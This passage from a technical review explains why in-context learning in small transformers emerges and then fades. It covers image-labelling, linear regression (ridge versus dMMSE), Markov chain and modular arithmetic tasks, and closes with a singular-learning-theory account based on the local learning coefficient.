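The researchers ran the full model with 12 random seeds. Mechanism 1 rose and fell in most runs, but in some the vectors never left the initial plateau. They had designed the model to produce the rise and fall, so its agreement with the transformer is weak evidence by itself. A detail they had not planned is stronger evidence. In the simulations, mechanism 2 briefly got worse just as mechanism 1 was nearly learned, and they then found a similar small setback in the transformer's loss on the CIWL evaluator. They suspect that competition from the newly formed ICL causes this setback, but they don't fully understand it.

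### Making ICL last

With μ set to zero in the model, mechanism 1 was learned first and stayed, while *d* shrank to zero. ICL should therefore persist in a real network if it is faster to learn than CIWL and just as accurate in the end.

ICL seemed less accurate because it has to match two different drawings, whereas CIWL matches the query with a label, which never varies. The researchers removed this disadvantage by making the matching image in the context identical to the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so CIWL was no easier. In the two-layer network, ICL now persisted, and the Flip score settled at 1.

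They repeated the experiment with the 12-layer network from the original demonstration. ICL showed no sign of declining over about 400 million sequences. This comparison is less decisive because ICL in the ordinary 12-layer run had only partly faded by then.

Bratulić and colleagues explain the benefit of exact copies differently. They argue that a network can hardly learn to look up information until its first layer carries that information forward, but carrying it forward has little benefit until the network can look it up. An exact copy makes the lookup trivial, so the first layer can learn to carry the information forward. They compared attention patterns in networks trained with and without copies, and found that heads that attend to the previous token formed only with copies. Identical images may therefore make ICL faster to learn and increase its final accuracy. The persistence of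 ICL fits the four-vector model, but doesn't show that ICL persists only because the offset is removed.

### Limits of a two-layer case study

The result depends on how the small network encodes position and on the data. ICL emerged when the network learned a separate vector for each position in the sequence, but not with two other common ways of encoding position. Larger networks don't have this restriction. The researchers suspect that a two-layer network has trouble learning to attend to the previous token without these learned vectors. With 1,600 classes of 20 images, ICL was never the dominant strategy, and with 1,600 classes of five images it never appeared.

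Adding feed-forward layers made little difference in the main setting, but with 12,800 classes of five images each, ICL faded and then came back. The four-vector model doesn't obviously explain this, since *a* stays at zero once *d* reaches its target. The researchers couldn't say where such networks would end up, and limited their main analysis to attention layers.

In-weights learning can also come first and delay ICL. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained to complete pairs of tokens. The paper proves that once the network has stored the usual pairs, the gradient for ICL shrinks to a fraction *r* + (1 − *r*)*v* of its former size. Here *r* is the share of queries about rare tokens that the network can't memorize, and *v* is the share of common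 tokens that appear with an unusual partner. If both are 10 percent, the gradient falls to 19 percent of its original size. In the four-vector model, E₂ has a similar effect on *a*.

The difference in order probably comes from how hard it is to store the associations. In the analysis by Musat and colleagues, every token has its own vector at right angles to all the others, and one simple change to the output weights stores all the pairs. The image network has to fit 12,800 classes, each with 20 different drawings, into vectors of 64 numbers. But Musat and colleagues found the same mix of cooperation and competition in a three-layer network, which can form an induction circuit in three ways. Two of the circuits shared a first-layer component and helped each other, and both competed with the third, which used the same layers differently.

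Induction heads also can't explain every case of fading. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that a general strategy gives way to memorization even in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that in three language models with about a billion parameters, the heads that carry out induction changed during training, but induction itself remained.

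## Which general method appears and fades in regression tasks?

The general method is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear rule to noisy data. Transformers can learn to apply it to examples in their input, and some later replace it with a method that works only on the tasks they trained on. Both methods have exact formulas, so researchers can compare a network's predictions with those of each method on the same input, which they could not do in the image-labelling experiments.

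### The task and its two ideal predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, set up the version of the task that later work adopted. Before training, they drew a fixed pool of M weight vectors, each a list of D numbers from a standard normal distribution. Each vector *w* is one task, and M is the task diversity. To make a training sequence, they picked a task from the pool, drew K random inputs, and computed an output for each:

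y = w·x + noise

The product w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the noise is normally distributed with variance σ². The network never receives *w*. It must predict the output for each input from the earlier pairs, and the training loss is the mean squared error of these predictions. The inputs and the noise are new in every sequence, so only the tasks in the pool can repeat.

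The best prediction depends on the prior, the probabilities assigned to the possible values of *w* before seeing any examples. Bayes' rule updates these probabilities using the examples. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error uses the average of *w* under the updated probabilities.

One possible prior gives equal probability to each of the M vectors in the pool and none to any other. The average is then

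ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Rᵢ / 2σ²)

where Rᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that task *i* makes on the examples so far, and the pᵢ add up to 1. This is the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE. It is the memorizing solution, because it requires knowledge of every task in the pool.

The other prior is the normal distribution from which the pool itself came, so *w* could be any vector. The average is then

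ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression. It is the generalizing solution, since the formula contains no stored tasks.

Both predictors use the examples in the context. In this respect dMMSE resembles CIWL, the hybrid strategy in the image experiments. dMMSE has the lowest possible training loss for any finite M, but its advantage over ridge shrinks as M grows because a larger pool more closely resembles the normal distribution.

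### An example with two training tasks

In one dimension, a task is a slope. Suppose the pool contains the slopes 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the context contains one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5. This point lies on a line with slope 0.5, which is not in the pool. The next input is x = 2, so the right answer is 1.

Slope 1 misses the example by 0.5, so its weight is exp(−0.25/0.5) = 0.607. Slope −1 misses by 1.5, so its weight is exp(−2.25/0.5) = 0.011. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so dMMSE estimates the slope as 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964 and predicts 1.93. Ridge estimates the slope as 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4 and predicts 0.80.

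The table also includes a training task and the effect of repeating the same example four times. For simplicity, every example lies exactly on its line.

| True slope | Examples | Right answer at x = 2 | dMMSE | Ridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (in the pool) | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 1 (in the pool) | 4 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 (unseen) | 1 | 1 | 1.93 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 (unseen) | 4 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.94 |

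On the training task, dMMSE is almost perfect after one example, while ridge needs more. On the unseen task, further examples improve ridge's estimate but move dMMSE's all the way to the wrong slope. The experiments therefore evaluate on unseen tasks, using the OOD loss, which is the error on sequences whose weight vectors are newly drawn from the normal distribution.

### The task diversity threshold

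Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on regression problems with eight dimensions and 16 examples. With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformers matched dMMSE and did badly on unseen tasks. With more tasks, they did much better than dMMSE on unseen tasks and came close to ridge at a pool size where dMMSE was still far from it.

The transformers outperformed even a blurred version of dMMSE, which the researchers used to test whether a network might look general simply because it stores the tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task in dMMSE with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the amount of blur that worked best on unseen tasks.

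The researchers then varied the number of training sequences while keeping the pool of tasks fixed. More training made the networks less like ridge when the pool had 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, but more like ridge when it had 32,768 or more, even though dMMSE would still have given a lower training loss. They called the number of tasks at which the effect reverses the "task diversity threshold". The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about 16,000 tasks at 8 dimensions to about 65,000 at 32. Weight decay, which is similar to L2 regularization, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

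*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports a similar shift on noiseless regression problems. Networks trained on few tasks did about as well as dMMSE on tasks lying between two training tasks, and networks trained on many tasks did better.

### The first reports of forgetting

The threshold experiments mostly compared finished networks, but Raventós and colleagues also followed a smaller, four-layer network during training. When the number of training tasks was below this network's threshold of 2,048 to 4,096, its predictions first moved towards ridge and then away from it. For pools of up to 1,024 tasks, the number of steps the network took to come closest to ridge grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks about doubled the steps. The researchers used these results mainly as evidence that training proceeds differently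 on the two sides of the threshold.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, treated the reversal as a phenomenon of its own and named it "forgetting". They trained one network for each pool size from 2 to 1,048,576, doubling each time. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the OOD loss fell until it equalled the loss on training tasks, and then it rose. At their best, these networks agreed with ridge on unseen tasks. By the end of training they were between ridge and dMMSE, so the forgetting was incomplete. Networks with smaller pools never fully generalized, and those with larger pools generalized and didn't forget. Forgetting also occurred in a harder regression problem where the outputs depended on products of pairs of inputs.

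### How the path changes with the number of tasks

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed the network much more closely throughout training. They trained a two-layer network with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. Separate runs used pools of 1 to 32,768 tasks, and one run used a new task for every sequence. All runs started from the same weights, and each larger pool contained all the tasks of the smaller ones, so every network trained on the first task.

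| Tasks in the pool | OOD loss during training | Step of lowest OOD loss | Predictions at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | Lowest almost at once | 0 to 40 | Near dMMSE |
| 6 and 8 | Dips partway towards ridge, then rises | 1,360 to 1,860 | Near dMMSE |
| 16 to 128 | Falls towards the level of ridge, then rises to that of dMMSE | 2,570 to 14,700 | Near dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | Falls, then rises partway | 24,900 to 29,700 | Between the two |
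| 362 or more | Falls and stays low | 28,300 or later | Near ridge |

The two runs that ended between the predictors were still improving very slowly on their training tasks, so longer training might have brought them closer to dMMSE.

The boundary of a few hundred tasks is far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, but the two are not directly comparable. Carroll and colleagues used a shallower, wider network and half the noise variance, and they located the boundary by where networks ended up rather than by which way more training moved them.

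OOD loss measures a network's performance only on unseen tasks. To see whether its predictions on a training task also resembled those of ridge regression for a time, Carroll and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same 512 sequences from the task that all the pools shared. Each checkpoint makes 16 predictions per sequence, so its predictions form a list of 8,192 numbers, which is a point in 8,192-dimensional space. The checkpoints from a training run trace a path through that space.

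Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, so it can be used to plot such paths in two dimensions. The researchers applied it to all the runs together, leaving out ridge and dMMSE, and then marked where those two would lie. The first direction mostly tracked progress on the shared task. The second still lined up with the difference between ridge and dMMSE.

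With few tasks, the paths ran straight to dMMSE. As the number of tasks grew, the paths bent further towards ridge before turning to dMMSE. Above the threshold, they went to ridge and stayed there. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks therefore made ridge-like predictions for a while even on familiar tasks, where recognizing the task would have been more accurate. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity.

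The predictions for the third, fourth and fifth inputs contributed most to the second direction. With so few examples, eight unknown weights are still underdetermined, and the predictions depend heavily on the prior. Later in the sequence, almost any sensible method gives similar answers, so scoring only the last prediction could miss most of the change.

The picture calls for some caution because principal component analysis produces smooth curves with turning points even from random motion. The two directions account for only 27.5 percent of the variation, and the paths look different if the checkpoints are evenly spaced. Carroll and colleagues trust the bend because its timing matches the independently measured OOD loss.

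### What matching predictions can't establish

A network whose predictions are close to those of ridge on average could still be using a different procedure, one that gives similar answers on typical inputs and different ones elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their networks follow either predictor on all sequences, and they didn't work out how the networks compute their predictions.

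Even when two priors lead to identical predictions, the probabilities behind them can differ. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example with two unknown weights and one observation, in which the weights add up to 1. Under one prior, the updated probabilities form a single hump centred on 0.5 for each weight. Under another, they favour solutions in which one weight is much larger than the other, but each weight still averages 0.5. Both priors therefore give a best guess of 0 for the first weight minus the second, but the first prior makes values near 0 the most likely, while the second favours values on either side of 0.

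To infer these underlying probabilities, Aswadi and colleagues had the network continue a sequence with outputs sampled from its own predictions, then fitted a weight vector to the completed sequence. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of weight vectors, which shows the probabilities the network implicitly assigns to possible hidden tasks. With 32 tasks in the pool, this distribution first approached the one for ridge and later moved towards the one for dMMSE. This is better evidence than matching predictions alone, but it still concerns the network's behaviour, not its mechanism.

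With eight tasks, the distribution matched dMMSE on training tasks but matched neither predictor on new ones. The researchers can't tell whether the network differs from both predictors on new tasks or whether their method fails there, because the method relies on assumptions they couldn't verify for a trained network. "Near dMMSE" is therefore a safer description of the network on training tasks than on new ones.

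### Does the general method last above the threshold?

Since dMMSE always has the lower training loss, a network above the threshold could still lower that loss by memorizing. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network four times as long, for 2 million steps, and the threshold did not move. But their learning rate (the size of the weight changes) shrank towards the end, which could have hidden a late switch. Carroll and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the first third of training. Their network with 362 tasks had its lowest OOD loss at step 28,300 and was still near ridge more than 120,000 steps later. It had either settled there or was drifting away too slowly to matter within the run.

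*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* favours slow drift. It reproduces the shift from ridge to dMMSE and finds the same pattern in a simpler task, predicting the type of the next ball drawn from an urn. In the urn task, even networks trained on many urns moved slowly towards the memorizing predictor, contrary to the view that more training only brings such networks closer to the general method. The time they took to get halfway from the general predictor to the memorizing one grew faster than the number of urns. Raventós and colleagues found that the delay in their regression runs grew more slowly than the number of tasks, but they measured when networks began to leave ridge, not when they were halfway to dMMSE.

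Limited capacity may also help ridge last, since a network needs capacity to store hundreds of tasks precisely. Larger networks had somewhat higher thresholds in Carroll and colleagues' experiments, and so did larger versions of the small network that Raventós and colleagues used. In the urn task, wider feed-forward layers led to more memorization. Carroll and colleagues also consider insufficient training and a loss of flexibility late in training as possible explanations, but reach no firm conclusion.

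Simplified networks can be analyzed exactly, but the analysis doesn't answer this question. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a result by Lu and colleagues for linear attention, a simplified form of attention. The model switches from memorizing to generalizing once there are more tasks than dimensions, and the paper finds that this also holds when the training tasks share some structure. However, one layer of linear attention can't compute the exponential weights in dMMSE, so, unlike a full transformer, it can't learn dMMSE as an alternative to a general method.

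Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the training of such a layer exactly. With 10 tasks, the test loss rose while the training loss fell, and with 100 tasks both fell. But the network trained repeatedly on a single sequence per task, so the rise is closer to ordinary overfitting. With 10 tasks, the network also never became good at new tasks, so it had no general method to lose.

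## How long does a general method last in Markov chain and modular arithmetic tasks?

The regression experiments left open how long a general method can last when a network trains on many tasks. In experiments with Markov chains, the general method lasts longer when the training data contains more chains, and with more than several thousand chains it may never fade.

### Four ways to predict the next state

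A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A table called a transition matrix lists these probabilities, with one row for each current state. In the experiments, researchers draw K random matrices before training and reuse them throughout, generating each new training sequence from one of them. The network must predict each next state without being told which matrix produced the sequence.

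Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and two training chains. The forward chain moves from A to B, B to C and C to A, and the backward chain reverses these moves, each with probability 0.8. In both chains, the other two possible next states have probability 0.1 each. The network has read A B C A B C A B A and must predict the next state.

One method is to count single states. A has occurred four times, B three times and C twice. Adding one to each count, so that no state gets a probability of zero, gives 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12. Another method is to count pairs, which here means looking at what followed each earlier A. B followed all three times, so after adding one to each count, B gets 4/6 and A and C get 1/6 each.

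The network could also recognize which chain produced the sequence. The sequence contains seven forward steps and one backward step, so the forward chain is 8⁶ (about 262,000) times as likely as the other to have produced it. The network can then use the forward chain's row for A. In this example, the network can't recognize the chain by counting how often each state appears, because both chains visit every state equally often in the long run. The best guess from those counts is the average of the two chains' rows for A.

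Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, use the names in this table:

| Strategy | Method | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-Gen | Count single states | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 2-Gen | Count pairs | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1-Mem | Recognize the chain from single states | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
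| 2-Mem | Recognize the chain from pairs | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Like dMMSE in the regression task, 2-Mem has the lowest possible training loss but works only for the training chains. More context from a new chain improves 2-Gen but makes 2-Mem assign more probability to a wrong answer, as with ridge and dMMSE.

On training chains, 2-Mem has an advantage because it needs little context. Gibson and colleagues calculated the loss of each ideal strategy for 128 chains with ten states each. 2-Mem came close to its best performance after reading about 100 states of a sequence, while 2-Gen needed about 10,000 to become comparable. Their networks read at most 256 states, so a network that relied on 2-Gen could always lower its loss by memorizing.

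### The experiments that found the strategies

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studied a Markov chain task with nothing to memorize, because every sequence came from a new chain. Two-layer transformers first gave all states equal probability, then counted single states, and then switched abruptly to counting pairs. One-layer transformers never made this switch. Networks learned to count pairs sooner when the training data was changed so that single-state counts carried no information, which suggests that the simpler method delays the better one.

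Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained networks on a fixed number of chains, from 4 to 2,048, and found all four strategies. To test whether a network was using pairs, they shuffled the sequence, which destroys its pairs but keeps its single-state counts. A large drop in performance shows that the network was using pairs. To detect memorization, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains.

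With 128 chains, the error on new chains fell sharply at about step 600 and later rose again, while the error on training chains did not. Park and colleagues described each checkpoint's predictions as a weighted average of the four strategies. They chose the weights using only sequences from training chains, but these weights also predicted the rise in error on new chains. Once 2-Mem had taken over, they could reconstruct the training chains' transition matrices from neurons in the feed-forward layers, which is direct evidence that the network had come to store the chains. They could not do this while 2-Gen was dominant.

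Larger networks were less likely to generalize. When Park and colleagues made the network four times as wide, 2-Gen appeared only with at least 1,024 chains, 16 times as many as the narrower network needed. They suggest that wider networks memorize faster. However, they held total computation fixed, so the wider network trained for fewer steps, which may also have affected the result. Simpler chains also favoured memorization. With two states instead of ten, 2-Gen almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

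### The circuits for counting and recognizing

Gibson and colleagues looked for the circuit behind each strategy in a similar two-layer transformer. They replaced the information passing along one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the network's predictions changed.

2-Gen uses a statistical induction head, which works like an ordinary induction head except that it averages over all the matches. At the final A in the example sequence, it attends to every state that followed an earlier A, and the average gives the proportion of times each state came next.

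2-Mem uses a circuit that encodes pairs, pools them and decodes the result:

φ = average of λ(previous state, current state) over the sequence

prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

The first attention layer brings the two states of each pair together, and the first feed-forward layer turns the pair into a vector, λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The second feed-forward layer, ψ, combines the average with the current state to produce the probabilities.

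The feed-forward layer in the encoding step is essential. If each pair's vector were just the sum of one part for the previous state and one for the current state, the average would depend only on how often each state occurred, so the forward and backward chains would look the same.

Gibson and colleagues call the average φ a task vector because it identifies the chain. They tested this by patching: they saved the second attention layer's output while the network read a sequence from one chain, then inserted it while the network read a sequence from a different chain. The network then made its predictions using the first chain's transition matrix and the second sequence's current state. So the feed-forward layer gets the chain's identity from the task vector and the current state from elsewhere.

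A task vector could in principle encode the pair counts instead of the identity of a chain. To test this, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers to read each kind of information from the vector. They found evidence that it encodes the chain's identity, but no evidence that it encodes the counts.

The simple circuit explains networks trained on 32 chains well. With 64 or 128 chains, reproducing the network's performance took many more connections, though patching still worked. The full circuit is therefore less certain for 128 chains, where 2-Gen forms and later fades.

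When 2-Mem replaces 2-Gen, the first layer still attends to the previous state, but the second layer changes from finding matches to averaging over the whole sequence. In the image-labelling network, the first layer changed and the second worked as before. So no single part of a transformer always changes when in-context learning fades.

### Below about 94 chains, the general method never forms

All the networks started with 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 chains, they went on to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem, without using 2-Gen. With more chains, they switched abruptly from 1-Gen to 2-Gen. At 94 chains, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some of the 64 networks formed 2-Gen early, and others still had not after 50,000 steps. The threshold also depends on the setup, since Park and colleagues saw 2-Gen appear temporarily with 64 chains.

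Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold by how quickly the two kinds of strategy develop. 2-Gen takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorizing takes longer when there are more chains. If 1-Mem develops first, it predicts well enough that little error remains for the network to learn 2-Gen from.

Two interventions support this explanation. In one, the researchers slowed the development of 2-Gen by cutting the training signal for attention to the previous state by a factor of ten. This didn't change what the network could compute, and they trained it ten times as long to compensate for the slower learning. The threshold roughly doubled, which would put it near 190 chains. In the other, they sped up memorization by giving the second feed-forward layer the identity of the chain that produced each sequence. This raised the threshold about tenfold, to roughly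 900 chains.

The researchers also worked out why 2-Gen takes time to form. As in the image-labelling network, attention to the previous state and matching are of little use without each other. In a simplified network with no chains to memorize, they found two weak statistical patterns that push training towards both. One is that a state is slightly more likely than usual to recur two steps later, which slightly favours attention to the previous state. When they removed this pattern from the data, that attention grew with the square of training time instead of in direct proportion to it, as their theory predicted.

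The theory also predicts that the delay grows as N/ln N, where N is the sequence length, if the network has to predict only the state after each sequence. Doubling the length from 256 to 512 would therefore make the delay about 1.8 times as long. The prediction held in simplified networks but not in ones with the position encoding that the main experiments used.

### The lifetime grows with the number of chains

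Between the lower threshold and a much higher one, 2-Gen forms and 2-Mem later replaces it. Gibson and colleagues measured how long 2-Gen lasted, from when it appeared until the training loss fell below that of an ideal 2-Gen predictor. Only memorization can achieve a loss that low. This end point marks when memorization gives the network an advantage, so the network might still do fairly well on new chains at that point.

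The lifetime was approximately proportional to

(K₂* − K)⁻²

where K is the number of chains and K₂* is the upper threshold, which the researchers estimate at about 7,000. With 1,000 chains, the distance to the threshold is 6,000, and with 4,000 chains it is 3,000. Halving the distance makes the lifetime four times as long. With 6,000 chains, it would be 36 times as long as with 1,000. At the other end of the range, going from 100 to 1,000 chains lengthens it by only about a third.

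These ratios are rough because the formula above omits a linear offset that the researchers included in their fit, and because the threshold is an extrapolation. A second method gave a lower threshold. For each training chain, the researchers checked whether the network predicted that chain's sequences better than 2-Gen did, allowing a small margin for chance. Beyond about 256 chains, networks memorized only some of them, and the share fell as the number of chains grew. Extending this trend to zero gives a threshold of about 5,000. With that threshold and the same exponent, 2-Gen would last 16 times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, instead of four times.

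Above the upper threshold, the network seems unable to store the chains well enough for 2-Mem to outperform 2-Gen. The task diversity threshold in regression is more like this upper threshold than the lower one, because more training also stops favouring memorization above it. But Gibson and colleagues can't rule out a very late switch, since the training loss was still falling slowly.

To find out what limits storage, the researchers built a smaller network containing only the steps of the 2-Mem circuit. Adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed the maximum number of chains for which the network could outperform 2-Gen. Removing a layer from the decoder cut that number about tenfold, and longer task vectors increased it. The main difficulty therefore seems to be turning a task vector back into the right transition probabilities, rather than telling the chains apart.

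The smaller network had no induction head, but with enough chains and a long enough task vector it came close to 2-Gen on new chains too. So a network that makes the same predictions as 2-Gen may not use an induction head.

### Modular arithmetic

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, found a similar rise and fall in a task with exact answers. Each task is a rule of the form

z = ax + by mod 29

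where "mod 29" means taking the remainder after division by 29. The network reads up to 32 examples of *x*, *y* and *z*, but never sees *a* and *b*. There are 29² = 841 possible rules. The researchers trained on some of them and tested on others, using pairs of *x* and *y* that had not appeared in training.

Tianyu He and colleagues trained a six-layer network on 256 rules. It became better at unseen rules and then worse again within 200,000 steps. By the end, it had largely lost the ability to work out a new rule from examples, so they used early stopping, keeping a checkpoint from before the decline. With more training rules, the general method lasted to the end of training. They think competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one probably causes the decline, but they didn't test this by intervening on either circuit.

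The decline occurred despite much stronger weight decay than Gibson and colleagues used. L2 regularization, which is similar to weight decay, had preserved in-context learning in the image experiments, but it may not do so in other tasks.

Depth affected both how well the networks generalized and whether that ability lasted. Two-layer networks mainly used an example whose inputs were a multiple of the new ones. Under the rule *z* = 2*x* + 3*y*, for instance, the inputs (1, 2) give 8, so (2, 4) must give 16. Four-layer networks could also combine examples, which made them much more accurate on unseen rules. If (1, 2) gives 8 and (3, 1) gives 9, then (4, 3) must give 17.

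The ability sometimes faded in four-layer networks but not in two-layer ones. It lasted in four-layer networks when the researchers used more rules or a larger share of the possible inputs. Extra capacity thus helped the networks use a better general method, but it also made memorization easier. It had the same disadvantage in the Markov chain experiments, where wider networks needed more chains before 2-Gen appeared.

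He and colleagues could get these networks to learn the task only by including every rule equally often in each batch and giving all the rules the same inputs. They also chose the rules in groups of four that shared values of *a* and *b*. A later study of grokking on the same task, *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), also selects related rules and gives them shared inputs. It is therefore unclear how long the general method would last with less orderly data.

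## Is the fading a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity?

The lower training loss of dMMSE explains why many networks in the regression task end up near it, but not why they come close to ridge first. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal suggested that networks favour simple solutions, and ridge is simple in that it needs no stored tasks. But a fixed preference for simplicity doesn't explain why ridge later fades. Carroll and colleagues propose that accuracy and simplicity both count throughout training, and that accuracy counts for more as the network sees more data.

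### Complexity as a measure of how many nearby weights work

The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings produce the same function. Neural networks are such models, so the number of weights overstates how complex a trained network is. The theory uses a different measure of complexity, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts to individual solutions. The adapted measure is called the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ.

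A solution here is a weight setting with the lowest loss in its neighbourhood. It is surrounded by a region of weights whose loss is higher by less than a small tolerance ε. In the simplest case, the volume of this region is proportional to ε^λ as ε shrinks. Lau and colleagues give two examples with two weights each. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the area is proportional to ε^¼, so λ is ¼. Dividing ε by 16 divides the first area by 16 but the second by only 2. The second solution is simpler because its weights can be set less precisely. In an ordinary statistical model with *d* parameters that all matter, λ is *d*/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters.

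### How the preferred solution changes with more data

In the regression task, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of possible tasks as a predictor reads a sequence. Here it updates the probabilities of possible weights as the training data grows. After *n* examples, a weight setting with average loss ℓ has a probability proportional to e^(−nℓ), multiplied by its prior probability. Near a solution, only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum keep much of this probability, and the volume of that region is proportional to (1/n)^λ. The whole neighbourhood therefore has a probability roughly proportional to e^(−nℓ) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this quantity is the free energy:

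free energy ≈ nℓ + λ ln n

The solution with the lower free energy is more probable. Suppose a general solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a memorizing one, but an LLC 20 lower, equivalent to about 40 fewer effective parameters.

| Examples *n* | Extra free energy of the general solution (0.01*n*) | Extra free energy of the memorizing solution (20 ln *n*) | Preferred solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
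| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | General |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | General |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | Neither |
| 50,000 | 500 | 216 | Memorizing |

The preferred solution changes near *n* = 19,800 because the loss term grows in proportion to *n*, while the complexity term grows only with the logarithm of *n*. The change is abrupt, with the general solution's share of the probability dropping from over 99 percent at 19,200 examples to under 1 percent at 20,400.

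### What the theory predicts for few and many tasks

As tasks are added to the pool, the loss advantage of dMMSE shrinks, while its LLC should grow because the network has more tasks to store. Carroll and colleagues derive three predictions from this.

With only a few tasks, dMMSE should be both more accurate and simpler than ridge, so training should go straight to dMMSE. With an intermediate number, dMMSE should be more accurate but more complex, so the network should approach ridge first and turn toward dMMSE later, after a delay that grows with the number of tasks. With many tasks, the loss gap should be tiny and the complexity gap large, which would postpone the switch beyond the end of any practical run. For example, if the loss gap were 0.0001 and the LLC gap 200, dMMSE would become preferred only after about 35 million examples.

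The three predictions match the paths the networks took, but Carroll and colleagues already knew those paths. A better test is whether the LLC changes with the number of tasks as the explanation requires.

### Estimating the LLC of a trained network

The LLC depends on the architecture, so the formulas for ridge and dMMSE have no LLC of their own. Researchers can only estimate it for networks that have learned to approximate them. The estimate is

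λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of nearby weights − loss at the solution)

where nβ is a constant that controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. To find nearby weights, a sampler starts at the trained network and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on a random batch, a pull back towards the starting point, and random noise. At a simple solution, much of the noise goes in directions that barely affect the loss, so the average rise is small. Carroll and colleagues set nβ to 30, which means that an average rise of 1 would give an LLC of 30. They ran eight samplers of 4,000 steps from each network and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each.

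The results mostly agreed with the predictions. Networks trained on very few tasks had a lower final LLC than a network trained on unlimited tasks, which Carroll and colleagues used as the reference for ridge. The final LLC rose with the number of tasks and crossed this reference level at about the point where ridge began to appear temporarily. With many tasks, it settled at that level. Three smaller architectures gave similar results.

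The estimated LLC of the networks that ended near dMMSE stopped rising above 32 tasks, which doesn't fit the trade-off explanation, because storing 128 tasks should take more complexity than storing 32. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only partly approximated dMMSE. No network reached dMMSE above the task diversity threshold, so they could not measure its LLC there, and the prediction that it would be far more complex than ridge remains untested.

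The estimates also have technical weaknesses. Some samplers had not settled, particularly for fully trained networks with few tasks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that no theory guarantees that such samplers converge, and that tuning them can be demanding. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) found that a badly chosen step size can let the sampler move to a different solution with a lower loss, so that the estimate no longer describes the original solution.

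Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC throughout training. In some runs with an intermediate number of tasks, it spiked around when the loss on unseen tasks was lowest, as expected if a complex solution was replacing a simple one. In runs closer to the threshold, the spike was weak or absent. The LLC declined late in all the runs, which may have hidden the spike.

### Predicting behaviour from three fitted constants

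*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* turns a similar trade-off into numerical predictions. It describes a network's output as a weighted average of two ideal predictors:

output = *p* × memorizing prediction + (1 − *p*) × generalizing prediction

The weight *p* is the probability that an idealized learner would give to the memorizing predictor after *N* training steps:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − ln 2 × (*K*ₘ^β − *K*g^β)

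Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. *K*ₘ and *K*g are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The researchers estimated them by compressing each predictor's code and stored data, including its list of tasks, with ordinary file-compression software and counting the bits in the result. Unlike the LLC, this measure applies directly to the ideal predictors, but it doesn't account for which computations are easy for a transformer.

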